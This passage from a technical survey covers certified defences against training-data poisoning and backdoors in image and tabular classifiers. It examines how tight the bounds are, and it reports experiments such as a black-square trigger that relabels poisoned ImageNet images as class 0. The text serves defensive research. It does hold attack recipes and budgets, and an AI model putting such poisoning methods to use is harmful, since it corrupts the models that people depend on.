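AGT's budget $n$ is the number of poisoned examples in each batch, not in the whole training set. If an attacker poisons $n$ examples in total, all of them may fall in one batch, but no batch can contain more. A certificate for $n$ per batch therefore covers every such attack. It covers larger attacks only if no batch contains more than $n$ poisoned examples. However, the calculation assumes that the attacker can poison $n$ examples in every batch and choose new ones in each pass through the data, which further loosens the bound for an attacker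 with a fixed total. Because AGT's budgets are per batch, they are not directly comparable with the totals that partition aggregation certifies.

The 2024 experiments used large batches and mostly trained small networks or only the last layers of larger ones. For a network with 50 hidden neurons that predicts household electricity use, Sosnin and colleagues bounded the test error when an attacker could change the features of 100 examples in each batch of 10,000 by up to 0.01. The bounds loosened as they made the network wider or deeper. They also fine-tuned the last layers of PilotNet, which predicts steering angles from road images, and allowed the attacker to shift up to 300 labels per batch by up to 0.01.

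In the most practical example, a network was first trained to tell normal from abnormal retinal scans in the OCTMNIST dataset, with drusen, the rarest of the three abnormal classes, left out. Its dense layer was then fine-tuned on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them drusen, on the assumption that some of the new scans were poisoned. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on drusen from about 50% to over 80%. Certified accuracy fell to the original network's level only when the attacker could flip about 600 labels per batch, or 20% of the drusen scans. When the attacker could instead move features by up to 0.02, it fell to that level at about 500 poisoned scans. Below these limits, the certificate shows that fine-tuning on possibly poisoned data is still better than keeping the original network.

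The backdoor results on the same network were much weaker. Allowing a change of 0.009 to the test input pushed certified accuracy below 50% even with no poisoning. Sosnin and colleagues infer that the network is highly susceptible to evasion, but loose bounds could equally explain the low certified accuracy. They note that a tighter verifier could replace theirs at test time.

Guarantees were also limited on MNIST, where they trained a linear classifier for all ten digits on 32 features. Part of the reason is that intervals are especially loose for cross-entropy, the usual loss for several classes. Clipping gradients more tightly should strengthen the guarantee at some cost in accuracy, because it limits what each poisoned example can do. (The paper recommends *increasing* the clipping parameter, which is the wrong way round if that parameter is the largest gradient allowed.)

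In 2025, Sosnin and colleagues extended the framework to cover how far a model can change when its owner deletes some people's data, and how much a prediction can reveal about any one person in the training set. They also replaced intervals with mixed-integer programming, a slower but more precise form of optimisation, for bounding individual steps. In the one-weight example, calculating each update exactly would remove the error, because the calculation would use the same weight on both sides of the subtraction. With many weights, the bounds would become somewhat loose again whenever the method stored the result as a separate interval for each weight.

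### Vacuous bounds, unmodified training

Mohgaonkar and colleagues criticise AGT for bounds that become vacuous within a few training steps, especially with several classes. They also object that researchers had tested it only on small fully connected networks. This second objection isn't quite right, because the retinal and steering models contain convolutional layers, but AGT's bounds covered only the training of their dense layers.

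Sosnin and colleagues partly concede the first point, listing multi-class losses and long training among the method's limitations. They argue that AGT is useful because it certifies a given model and training algorithm without replacing them with an ensemble. A company that already trains one network could in principle analyse that network, or compare how well several proposed defences work. In practice, the company often has to change its training anyway, using larger batches, fewer passes and, against arbitrary replacements, clipped gradients.

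They also argue that AGT complements partition aggregation. Mohgaonkar and colleagues used AGT, the looser method, for finite networks in EnsembleCert. They raised the number of flipped labels one at a time until AGT could no longer certify a model's vote, then treated that number as the flips needed to switch the vote to any other class. An AGT certificate that covers even one flip improves on the vote count alone, so loose bounds can still be useful inside an ensemble.

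### Every training step in one problem

AGT loses information because it passes only a box of possible weights from one step to the next. In 2026, Sosnin and colleagues avoided this by writing the whole training run as a single mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. A yes-or-no variable for each training example records whether the attacker has altered it, and at most $n$ of these may be "yes" across the whole dataset. Other yes-or-no variables record which ReLUs are active at each step. Equations link the weights after each step to the weights before it, and others compute the test predictions.

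Verifiers for evasion solve similar problems, but the weights in those problems are constants, so each layer before its ReLUs is a linear function of the unknowns. During training, the weights are unknown too. Every layer then multiplies unknowns together, and each training step adds another copy of the network to the problem. The experiments therefore used a single linear layer and very small datasets:

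| Dataset | Training examples | Input features | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 80 | 4 | Tell two species of flower apart |
| Halfmoons | 100 | 2, expanded to 9 | Separate two synthetic classes |
| Diabetes | 320 | 10 | Predict the progression of the disease |

The solver had an hour on eight processor threads for each problem. On Halfmoons, this was enough for an exact answer only with fewer than six label flips. On the diabetes data, the solver found the optimal way to disrupt training by shifting 50 labels by up to 0.5 each, which made the training loss oscillate instead of settling.

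Tighter limits on the unknowns and a separate search for attacks made the solver faster. The tighter limits improved the certificate but hardly helped find attacks. The separate search swapped poisoned examples for clean ones and retrained many models in parallel, which found strong attacks quickly. When the attacker can flip about four labels or fewer, this search can try every combination and prove the answer by itself.

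On all of these problems, AGT and similar methods certified an accuracy of 0%. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the small datasets, in which one poisoned example makes up a large share of each batch. Exact solutions are therefore available only for problems where AGT guarantees nothing, so they cannot yet show how loose its bounds are on the larger problems where its guarantees are useful.

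### Why exact answers take so long

A better solver might handle more examples, but the NP-completeness result of Gupta and colleagues suggests a limit. Their proof starts with vertex cover, the standard hard problem of finding the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. It then turns this into the problem of finding the fewest label flips that let some linear classifier give the attacker's answer.

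Each point of the network becomes a training example with label −1 and a feature of its own. Each link becomes an example with label +1, the features of its two endpoints, and one extra feature that all links share. The test example has only the extra feature, and the attacker wants it to be labelled −1.

Suppose first that the classifier adds up feature weights with no constant term. The attacker's goal requires the extra feature to have a negative weight. A link example can then be positive only if at least one of its endpoints has a positive weight, which requires flipping the label of that endpoint's example. The flipped points therefore touch every link, so the minimum number of flips equals the size of the smallest vertex cover. Flipping a link example instead never reduces this number, because flipping one of its endpoints works equally well.

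The published proof sketch allows a constant term but doesn't account for its effect. If every weight is 1 and the constant is −1.5, the classifier fits all the original labels and already gives the output the attacker wants, so no flips are needed. Adding enough copies of an example with no features and the label +1 fixes this, because a negative constant would then require the attacker to flip too many labels. The argument then works as before.

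RobustRange, the tool by Gupta and colleagues, avoids the hard problem by computing the lower and upper bounds described earlier, which takes a few minutes per test point. Its lower bound is weak partly because each piece of the data may use a different classifier. If a piece has fewer examples than features, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels, so the piece adds nothing to the bound. The film-review data had 6,920 examples with 768 features each, and splitting them into 20 pieces leaves 346 examples per piece. The average lower bound on this dataset was 0.00.

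The hardness result concerns every classifier that could fit the altered labels. A given training procedure produces only one of them, and for some procedures the effect of a flipped label is easy to calculate.

### Training as a sum over examples

Extremely wide neural networks have such a procedure. Their behaviour depends on the neural tangent kernel, a measure of how strongly training on one input affects the output for another. For inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$ and a network $f$ with weights $\theta$, it is

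$$Q_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_\theta\,\langle \nabla_\theta f(x_i), \nabla_\theta f(x_j)\rangle,$$

the inner product of the two output gradients, averaged over random starting weights. In the limit of infinite width, training with a soft-margin loss gives the same predictions as a support vector machine (SVM) that uses this kernel. With two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, the SVM's prediction for a test input $t$ is the sign of

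$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, Q_{ti}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le C.$$

Training assigns each training example a weight $\alpha_i$. The regularisation constant $C$ caps each weight, so a smaller $C$ means stronger regularisation.

LabelCert (Sabanayagam et al., 2025), which also covers graph networks, computes an exact certificate for this SVM. Flipping a label also changes the $\alpha_i$, so each candidate attack contains its own training problem. LabelCert replaces that inner problem with the conditions its solution must satisfy, then solves the result with a mixed-integer solver. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, this method works only for a few hundred labelled examples.

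Their own method, ScaLabelCert, makes $C$ so small that the inner problem disappears. Training an SVM means minimising a function whose slope with respect to $\alpha_i$ is

$$\sum_j y_i y_j \alpha_j Q_{ij} - 1.$$

Since no $\alpha_j$ exceeds $C$, the sum is at most $C\sum_j |Q_{ij}|$. If $C$ is small enough to keep this below 1 for every $i$, the slope is always negative. Raising any $\alpha_i$ then lowers the function, so training raises every $\alpha_i$ to $C$, whatever the labels are. The prediction becomes the sign of $\sum_i y_i Q_{ti}$, where each label has a fixed influence.

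The attacker's best strategy is now to flip the most influential labels first. Suppose five training examples contribute 4, 3, 2, 2 and −1 to the winning side, for a total of 10. Flipping a label reverses its contribution, so flipping the first lowers the total to 2, and flipping the second as well lowers it to −4 and changes the prediction. The prediction therefore survives any one flip, but not every pair of flips. Sorting $n$ contributions takes time proportional to $n\log n$, whereas LabelCert may need exponential time. A similar calculation for each rival class gives an exact certificate for a model with several classes.

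### What the small constant costs

With such a small $C$, training no longer gives more weight to difficult examples. Mohgaonkar and colleagues point out that the model then amounts to a vote among neighbours, weighted by the kernel. They report that its accuracy remains competitive, but most of the learning happens before this training. On CIFAR-10, the inputs are features from a pretrained network, and the wide network on top is essentially a linear classifier because it has one hidden layer and no non-linear activation.

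This is the single model described earlier that still had certified predictions at 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also compared it with AGT, which they applied to a linear layer trained for two passes on the same features. ScaLabelCert certified more predictions at every clipping level they tried. The two models were similar but not identical, so the gap is not an exact measure of how loose AGT's bounds are. If the comparison used AGT's usual budget of flips per batch, AGT also had to defend against a stronger attacker, because ScaLabelCert's budget covers the whole dataset.

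Wide networks trained with a squared loss do not need a small $C$. Their predictions are weighted sums of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the kernel and a regularisation constant $\lambda$. Computing these weights requires the kernel value for every pair of training examples, about 2.5 billion values for CIFAR-10. Mohgaonkar and colleagues therefore tested an unpartitioned model of this kind only on the digits 1 and 7. Its certified accuracy was close to 80% at an attack size where the certified accuracy of the best ensemble of the same models had fallen to zero.

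Neither version extends beyond label flips. Altering the images would also change the kernel values, so the contributions would no longer be fixed and sorting them would no longer find the best attack.

The match with the kernel model is exact only at infinite width. A real network's output can differ by a constant times $\ln w/\sqrt{w}$, where $w$ is the width of its narrowest layer. The difference shrinks slowly as width grows, since this factor is about 0.22 for a thousand neurons and 0.014 for a million, and its actual size also depends on the constant. A few label flips may leave the kernel model's winning margin smaller than this difference, and the real network could then give another answer. ScaLabelCert's result for a finite network can therefore be too high as well as too low. It is a strict guarantee only if the margin left after the attack exceeds a proven limit on the difference.

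## What changes when smoothing is applied to training data?

Bounding training directly requires either following every gradient step or using a model whose predictions are simple sums over the labels. Randomized smoothing requires neither. The proof by Cohen and colleagues doesn't depend on the input being a single image, so the input can also be a whole training set together with a test point. The function to smooth is then the whole process of training a model and using it to classify the test point.

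The certifier randomly alters the training set, trains a model on the result, records the model's prediction and repeats this many times. If one class wins the vote by a large enough margin, no small change to the original training set can alter the winner. Training doesn't have to be repeatable, because the vote also averages over the random choices made during training.

The main drawback is that every vote now requires a newly trained model. With 1,000 models, even a unanimous vote can't certify a Gaussian radius above $2.46\sigma$. The same models can classify every test input, but an unlucky batch of models then affects every input. Rose and Oprea therefore use confidence bounds that hold for every class and test input at once. On CIFAR-10, this lowers the largest vote share provable with 1,000 models from 0.993 to about 0.98. The noise also has to hide changes anywhere in the training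 data, which for CIFAR-10 means about 154 million pixel values.

### Random labels without random sampling

The first scheme of this kind covers an attacker who flips training labels and leaves the features alone. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, flip each label at random with probability $q$ and take the majority answer over all the models that could result. With two classes, if the winner has probability $p$, the prediction survives any $m$ flips by the attacker as long as

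$$m \le \frac{-\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\,\ln\frac{1-q}{q}}.$$

More label noise allows a larger $m$ for the same $p$, but it also makes the models disagree more, which lowers $p$.

Sampling would make this formula almost useless at moderate noise. With $q = 0.1$, a unanimous vote of 100,000 trained models would certify two flips. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling by using least-squares regression on fixed features. The model's output for a test point is then a weighted sum of the training labels, $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i$, with weights that depend only on the features and a regularisation constant. With labels 0 and 1, the model predicts 1 if the sum is at least one half. Random flips make the sum a total of independent random terms, and the Chernoff inequality, a standard limit on how far such totals stray from their average, bounds the probability of the losing answer. The certifier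 trains no noisy models, and the certificate carries no sampling error. (In the experiments, the regularisation constant was itself estimated from the labels, so an attacker could shift it slightly. Strictly, the proof doesn't cover this.)

On Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish, a simple attack could change over 99% of an undefended network's predictions with at most 23 label flips per prediction. The smoothed classifier, with $q = 0.0001$, had a certified accuracy of 81.3% at 23 flips. By the formula above, certifying a prediction at 23 flips requires the losing answer to have a probability below $10^{-184}$, which is too small to establish by sampling. At that noise level, 84% of random draws flip no labels, so the smoothed classifier is nearly the same as ordinary least squares.

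On CIFAR-10, half of the test images were correctly classified and certified against up to 175 label flips, and certified accuracy stayed above chance up to 427 flips, nearly 1% of the labels. These certificates are loose for two reasons. The formula is general, and an exact count of the possible label patterns certifies about twice as many flips for the same $p$. The Chernoff inequality also underestimates $p$.

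Levine and Feizi certified far more flips with their partition ensemble, with a median of 392 on CIFAR-10. They note that on MNIST the smoothed linear classifier was less than 60% accurate on clean data and could not certify most images at 200 flips, while their ensemble certified a median of over 600. Much of the MNIST difference probably comes from the models, because the linear classifier had only 30 features per image.

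Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that their defence also covers attackers who alter images and keep the labels, since an altered image with its original label resembles an original image with an altered label. The theorem doesn't support this, because the proof assumes the weights $\alpha_i$ are fixed, and altering one image changes the weights for all the others.

### Gaussian noise on every training image

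To cover altered images, Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, add Gaussian noise to every feature of every training example. The attacker adds patterns $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_m$ to $m$ of the examples, and the prediction is safe if

$$\|\delta_1\|_2^2 + \dots + \|\delta_m\|_2^2 < R^2.$$

Here $R$ is the radius that the same votes would certify for a single image, using the formula that includes the runner-up. The left side adds up the changes across the training set, so the certificate covers an attack that adds one pattern to $m$ examples only if the pattern's norm is below $R/\sqrt{m}$.

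The certificate guarantees less than "robust to backdoors" suggests. It compares the predictions of two models, one trained with the attacker's patterns and one without, on the same test input containing the trigger. The trigger could still change the prediction by itself, as in an evasion attack. Both training sets also keep any labels the attacker assigned, so the certificate doesn't cover mislabelled examples.

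Levine and Feizi pointed out that the early version of RAB certified very little. For the digits 1 and 7, the largest certificate it reported was 2 pixels' worth of change across all 13,007 training images. They attributed this to the fact that smoothing scales poorly with dimension, which is a severe problem when the input is an entire dataset.

The 2023 version of RAB still measures the attack over the whole training set, but its main experiments use very little training data. Weber and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on 0.1% of MNIST (60 images) or CIFAR-10 (50 images) and used triggers with a norm of 0.1, equivalent to changing one pixel by about 25 levels. They tested only triggered inputs that had fooled an undefended model. RAB certified about 24% of these on both datasets and 9% to 16% on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The same ensembles classified about 40%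 correctly on MNIST, 43% on CIFAR-10 and 30% to 39% on ImageNette, leaving many correct classifications uncertified.

The limit behind the original criticism remains. With 1,000 models and the CIFAR-10 setting of $\sigma = 0.2$, the total certified change can't exceed 0.49, which covers a trigger of norm 0.1 in at most 24 images. This maximum is the same for a training set of 50 images as for one of 50,000.

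Noise in the training set also creates a mismatch, because the models learn from noisy images and then classify clean ones. Weber and colleagues therefore add noise to the test image too, using a hash of the trained model's file as the random seed. This makes the extra noise part of the model, so the proof still holds. On ImageNette, adding this noise raised certified accuracy at small radii from around 20% to around 80%.

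Weber and colleagues can compute the vote exactly, without training any models, for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give an input the majority label of the most similar training examples. Their method certified 33% to 42% of the triggered inputs on a small spam-email dataset, but less than 2% on images.

### Removing the noise before training

In *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) deal with the mismatch by cleaning the training images. They add Gaussian noise to every image, remove it with a ready-made diffusion model (a generative network trained to turn noise back into images), and train a classifier on the result. They repeat this with fresh noise, count the classifiers' votes and apply Cohen and colleagues' formula to the counts. They say that denoising may make the guarantee somewhat loose. The guarantee stays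 sound because the theorem allows any training procedure, and denoising counts as the first step of training.

The method works only against clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker makes small changes to training images and leaves their labels correct. As with RAB, the certified limit applies to the total change across all images. The attacker must also be unable to alter the diffusion model, since the proof treats it as fixed.

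Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 models in 1.7 days on one GPU. Clean accuracy ranged from 92% to 58%, depending on the noise. They also tested seven published attacks. When the defender fine-tuned a pretrained network, noise of 0.1 cut the success rate of the strongest attacks from 99% or 100% to at most 4%, while clean accuracy fell by less than half a point. Against networks trained from scratch, attacks still succeeded 2% to 16% of the time.

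These attack results are much better than the certificate guarantees. Hong and colleagues found that a single denoised training run can stop an attack, but a single run provides no certificate. Even if 10,000 models all agree, noise of 0.1 certifies a total change of at most 0.32. If an attacker altered 500 images, or 1% of CIFAR-10, the certificate would cover the attack only if the average change per image were below about 0.014.

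### Small samples, then noise

RAB and diffusion denoising keep every poisoned image in every training run. Bagging trains each model on a small random sample that leaves out most of the poisoned images, but its ordinary certificate assumes that the attacker controls the vote of any model whose sample contains poison. If an attacker has poisoned 1% of the data, 63% of samples of 100 examples contain poison, so no majority vote can be certified.

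BagFlip, a method by Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022), adds noise to the samples so that one containing a poisoned example can still be useful for certification. It draws examples at random, then replaces each feature and label, with a fixed probability, by a random value. The attacker may alter a limited number of training examples, and a limited number of features in each of them and in the test input. BagFlip counts how many features change, regardless of the size of each change, and treats the label as one more feature. If a sample contains $s$ poisoned examples, each with up to $c$ changed features, and the trigger changes $t$ features of the test input, the certifier has to allow for $sc + t$ altered values.

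Treating labels as features causes problems when labels and features have different numbers of possible values. Rose and Oprea point out that BagFlip can't certify against an attack on the labels when pixels are black or white and there are ten classes. Hong and colleagues wrote in 2024 that BagFlip's certificates had been shown to work only on toy datasets such as MNIST.

### Four budgets in one calculation

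Each of these schemes needed its own proof, and a new kind of noise or attacker would need another. Rose and Oprea's framework, which appeared in October 2026, replaces the separate proofs with a calculation assembled from parts. The attacker has the four budgets described earlier, three for the training data and one for the test input. The defender draws a small sample and adds any of several kinds of noise to the features, labels and test input. The result is a region of certified budgets instead of a single radius, because a smaller feature change may allow more poisoned examples.

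The calculation uses $f$-divergences, a family of measures of how much two probability distributions differ. For a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$, the divergence of $P'$ from $P$ is

$$D_f(P'\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\left[f\!\left(\frac{P'(z)}{P(z)}\right)\right].$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of randomised data that the defender gets from the clean training set, and $P'$ is the distribution from a poisoned set. The certifier bounds the divergence between $P$ and $P'$, then finds the vote shares within that bound that are worst for the leading class. The prediction is safe if that class still wins with those shares.

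Total variation, the simplest member of the family, shows how this works. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $P'$ give to any event. If it is at most $\tau$, no class can gain or lose more than $\tau$ of the vote, so a lead of more than $2\tau$ is safe. Suppose each model trains on $k$ examples drawn with replacement from $n$, of which $m$ are poisoned, and each poisoned example differs from the original by an $\ell_2$ distance of at most $c$. With Gaussian noise,

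$$\tau = \sum_{s=0}^{k} \Pr[s \text{ poisoned examples in the sample}]\left(2\Phi\!\left(\frac{c\sqrt{s}}{2\sigma}\right) - 1\right).$$

The number $s$ has a binomial distribution with $k$ draws and probability $m/n$. If the test input includes a trigger of norm $t$, $c\sqrt{s}$ becomes $\sqrt{c^2 s + t^2}$.

For samples of 100, noise of 0.5 and 1% poison, the formula gives:

| Largest change to each poisoned image | $\tau$ | Lead needed (percentage points) |
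|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 58 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 96 |
| 2 | 0.62 | impossible |
| Unlimited | 0.63 | impossible |

The full method uses hockey-stick divergences, which measure how far the probability of an event under one distribution can exceed $\beta$ times its probability under the other. Checking every value of $\beta$ gives a certificate at least as strong as the one from total variation alone.

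### Exact recoveries and two sources of slack

Rose and Oprea prove that their framework gives the same certificates as BagFlip and, for attackers who replace examples, the 2021 bagging certificate by Jia, Cao and Gong. It also reproduces RAB's certificate if the calculation uses RAB's own limit on the total change. For random label flips, it gives a tight certificate, but the defender has to train an ensemble to estimate the votes. It doesn't reproduce the faster, looser formula for least squares.

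They identify two steps that can add slack. The first replaces the set of distributions an attacker can produce with a larger set, defined by limits on divergences. This adds no slack if the exact hockey-stick divergence is available for every $\beta$, because the certificate is then the best possible from the vote shares alone.

In the second, they replace the exact divergence with an upper bound, the average over all possible samples used in the formula for $\tau$. The bound is what the divergence would be if the training procedure also received a record of which examples had been drawn. Without added noise, and if all examples differ, the sample already contains this information and the bound is exact. Once noise obscures the examples, the real training procedure has less information than the bound assumes, so the prediction may be more robust than its certificate guarantees. BagFlip's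 certificate has the same slack, which is why the two agree.

### What sampling adds to noise

Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for each MNIST ensemble and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 ensemble. Limiting the change to each poisoned image helped only when the limit was small. On MNIST, certificates against changes of up to 1 were much larger than those for bagging without noise. For changes of up to 2, the advantage had almost disappeared, which is consistent with the table above.

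The largest improvement over RAB was against backdoors. For the digits 1 and 7, the attacker could change each poisoned image and the test image by up to 1. RAB gave no useful certificates above 0.5% poison, while the new method kept over 45% certified accuracy at 2%, or about 260 images. RAB was run with noise levels chosen for the new method, but better settings would hardly have helped. Even with 10,000 unanimous models and noise of 1, it could cover fewer than ten such images, far short of the 65 that make up 0.5% of the training set. At 2% poison, the new method's samples of 100 contain only two poisoned images on average, so the same noise has far fewer changes to mask.

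Gaussian noise was usually the best choice. Uniform noise was competitive only against $\ell_1$ attacks (which limit the sum of the pixel changes) with less than about 1.2% poison, and Laplace noise did slightly better than Gaussian against $\ell_1$ attacks at higher rates. Random labels improved on plain bagging only when there were two classes. With random labels, some predictions on the digits 1 and 7 were certified up to 3.5% poison. Rose and Oprea explain that a noisy image keeps much of its information, whereas a training example has only one label, which noise can replace entirely.

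Plain bagging always had the highest accuracy when there was no attack. It is also the better defence against large changes, because noise strong enough to hide them would make the images impossible to classify.

### Certificates from private training

The randomness can also enter during training, as it does in differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. A training procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if changing one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Rose and Oprea trace the use of differential privacy against poisoning to Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), who certified overall accuracy, and to Liu and colleagues (2023), who extended the approach to individual predictions.

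A bound for $m$ poisoned examples follows from changing them one at a time. Each step can divide the leader's probability by $e^{\varepsilon}$ and multiply the runner-up's by the same factor, so the prediction is safe if

$$e^{-m\varepsilon}p_A > e^{m\varepsilon}p_B, \qquad\text{or}\qquad m < \frac{\ln(p_A/p_B)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

If the leader has 60% and the runner-up 10%, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ certifies eight poisoned examples and $\varepsilon = 1$ certifies none. The bound weakens exponentially because each extra example applies the worst-case factor again. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ten poisoned examples reduce the leader's guaranteed share to 22%, and twenty reduce it to 8%. Real examples rarely all have the largest effect the definition allows, and in the same direction. A lower $\varepsilon$ certifies more poisoned examples but requires more noise in training, which reduces accuracy.

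Practical methods usually satisfy a weaker definition that allows a small additional probability $\delta$, which also grows with the number of changed examples. Liu and colleagues obtained larger certificates through a tighter analysis of how a group of changed examples can affect the model. Private training doesn't always improve other certificates; Weber and colleagues used it for RAB's base models and found no significant improvement in certified accuracy.

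Hockey-stick divergences connect this approach to data smoothing, because a pair $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ states that the divergence at $\beta = e^{\varepsilon}$ is at most $\delta$. Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026) use the whole curve of such pairs to certify private training against backdoors. One of their results, which Rose and Oprea derive again in their own framework, adds a trigger guarantee to partition aggregation. The defender picks one of the partition models at random and adds noise to the test input. If poison reaches $r$ of $N$ parts and the trigger can shift the vote of a clean model by at most $\tau_t$, the total shift is at most

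$$\frac{r}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{r}{N}\right)\tau_t.$$

If the training data is split into 50 parts, five of them are poisoned, and a trigger can shift 10% of the vote, the poison and the trigger together can shift 19% of the vote, so a lead of more than 38 points is safe. The defender trains the 50 models only once but needs many noisy copies of the test input.

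## How much of the certified gap is looseness, and how much is real weakness?

Certified accuracy is often far below the accuracy researchers measure when they attack the same system. The certificate may be loose, so that a better proof would certify more without any change to the model. The gap may also come from a weak attack, which makes the model look more robust than it is, and no proof can close a gap that arises this way. If the two figures describe different models, norms or budgets, as in the intrusion-detection experiment with the 30-point gap, the difference between them doesn't measure the looseness of the certificate or the weakness of the attack.

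### A backdoor in 1.28 million images

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, attacked partition ensembles with far more poison than the certificates cover. They split ImageNet's 1,281,167 training images, which span 1,000 classes and were reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, among up to 16 models. Even a unanimous vote of 16 models can certify at most 8 insertions or deletions, equivalent to four altered images.

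The attacker picks training images at random, paints a black square in the centre of each and relabels them as class 0. The attacker then adds the same square to all 50,000 validation images. The success rate is the share of these images that the system assigns to class 0.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Single model (%) | 3 models (%) | 9 models (%) | 16 models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 pixels | 32 | 70.27 | 54.20 | 50.64 | 22.51 |
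| 16 × 16 pixels | 128 | 95.04 | 90.78 | 88.70 | 83.50 |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 384 | 98.27 | 97.56 | 97.24 | 97.25 |
| 1 pixel | 1,281 | 67.36 | 15.45 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| 1 pixel | 3,843 | 80.89 | 75.04 | 16.93 | 2.13 |

With 32 poisoned images and the large trigger, using 16 models cut the attack's success rate from 70.3% to 22.5%. With 1,281 poisoned images and the one-pixel trigger, it cut the rate from 67.4% to 0.35%, about what it would be if the trigger had no effect.

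The first of these results shows how pessimistic the vote count is. If the hash function assigns 32 poisoned images at random, about 14 of the 16 models receive at least one. The certificate assumes the attacker controls all 14 votes. If that were true, the attack would succeed every time, but it failed on more than three quarters of the images, evidently because one or two poisoned images don't control a model that learns from 80,000.

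That explains why an ensemble can withstand more than its certificate guarantees, but not why it withstands more than a single model. When 0.1% of the training set is poisoned, splitting the data leaves about 0.1% of each part poisoned, but the number of poisoned images per model falls from 1,281 to about 80. Wang and Feizi suggest that a model with so few examples of the trigger overfits to them and doesn't learn a rule that carries over to new images, which they call poisoning overfitting. This effect depends on the attack as much as on the defence. A large black square is easier to learn, and with 384 such images, or about 24 for each of the 16 models, the attack works almost as well as against a single model.

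The experiment doesn't measure the slack for any particular input, because its success rates are averages over the validation set and a certificate concerns one prediction. If the attack succeeded, the true robustness of that prediction is below 32 altered images. A better attack might still succeed with fewer images where this one failed, because this one chose its images at random and used one trigger for every target. Measuring the slack would require repeated attacks on the same prediction with different budgets, or a tighter certificate such as EnsembleCert, which computes how many label flips change each vote.

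A failed attack also doesn't imply a correct answer, because any wrong answer other than class 0 counts as a failure. The 16-model ensemble is much less accurate than the single model on clean images.

### The same network under attack and under proof

For evasion, a fair comparison must use the same network, norm and attack size throughout. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists such figures for several CIFAR-10 networks trained to be certifiable against $\ell_\infty$ changes. TAPS and STAPS also combine attacks with interval bounds during training.

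| Size of change | Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | STAPS | 79.8 | 65.9 | 62.7 |
| 2/255 | SABR | 79.5 | 65.8 | 62.6 |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.9 | 35.4 | 35.3 |
| 8/255 | TAPS | 49.1 | 34.8 | 34.6 |
| 8/255 | SABR | 52.0 | 35.7 | 35.3 |

In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), looseness and weak attacks together account for at most 0.4 points at 8/255. De Palma's networks from 2026 have gaps between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack of about 1 point at 8/255 and 5.5 to 6.4 points at 2/255. A perfect verifier could therefore raise the certified accuracy of these networks by only a few points. When Kaulen and colleagues run only a fast, incomplete verifier, they likewise use accuracy under attack as an upper limit on what a complete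 verifier could certify.

For De Palma's teacher, a network with ordinary adversarial training, the verifier certified none of the images it tried at 8/255. The network's robust accuracy could therefore be anywhere up to the 41.62% it scores under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is strong, so most of this gap is probably looseness, but nobody has proved it.

A third comparison is between the best certified results and the best empirical ones. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust image classifiers with ordinary ones, reports that the robust CIFAR-10 models it tested kept 27% to 64% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The certified ReLU networks discussed here reach about 35%, roughly 29 points below the top of that range.

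Hardly any of those 29 points come from looseness in the certified networks' certificates. A successful attack proves that a network isn't robust on that image, and attacks succeed on most of the images that these networks don't certify. Many of the losses occur without any attack, since the certified networks classify only 49% to 55% of clean images correctly, compared with 82% to 94% for the models in *VanillaBench*. The certified networks are therefore weaker, but this is partly a result of loose bounds, because designers had to train the networks into a form that they could verify with intervals.

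Better training can recover some of the difference. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, like De Palma, use distillation from an adversarially trained teacher. Their loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{IBP}}.$$

The first term measures how far the student's class probabilities on an attacked image $x_{\text{adv}}$ are from the teacher's on the clean one. The second is the usual interval loss. In a common set-up, Melis and colleagues report certified accuracy up to 5.40 points higher than with distillation through internal features, the kind De Palma uses. A gain that large from changing the loss suggests that current certified networks haven't reached any basic limit.

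### When the norms differ

The 2025 paper also lists BRONet-L, a network with a built-in Lipschitz limit. It has 68.8% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks of 2/255 and 70.6% certified accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255. The certified figure can be higher only because the two figures concern different attackers. Against the same attacker, a sound certificate cannot give a certified accuracy above the network's accuracy under attack.

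The $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ figures concern different attackers. On a CIFAR-10 image, changing every pixel value by 2/255 gives a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of about 111/255. The network's certified accuracy is 42.5% at an $\ell_2$ radius of 108/255, so its certified accuracy over the whole $\ell_\infty$ box is slightly lower. The relevant gap is therefore about 26 points, and part of it arises because the certificate has to cover a ball that contains the box.

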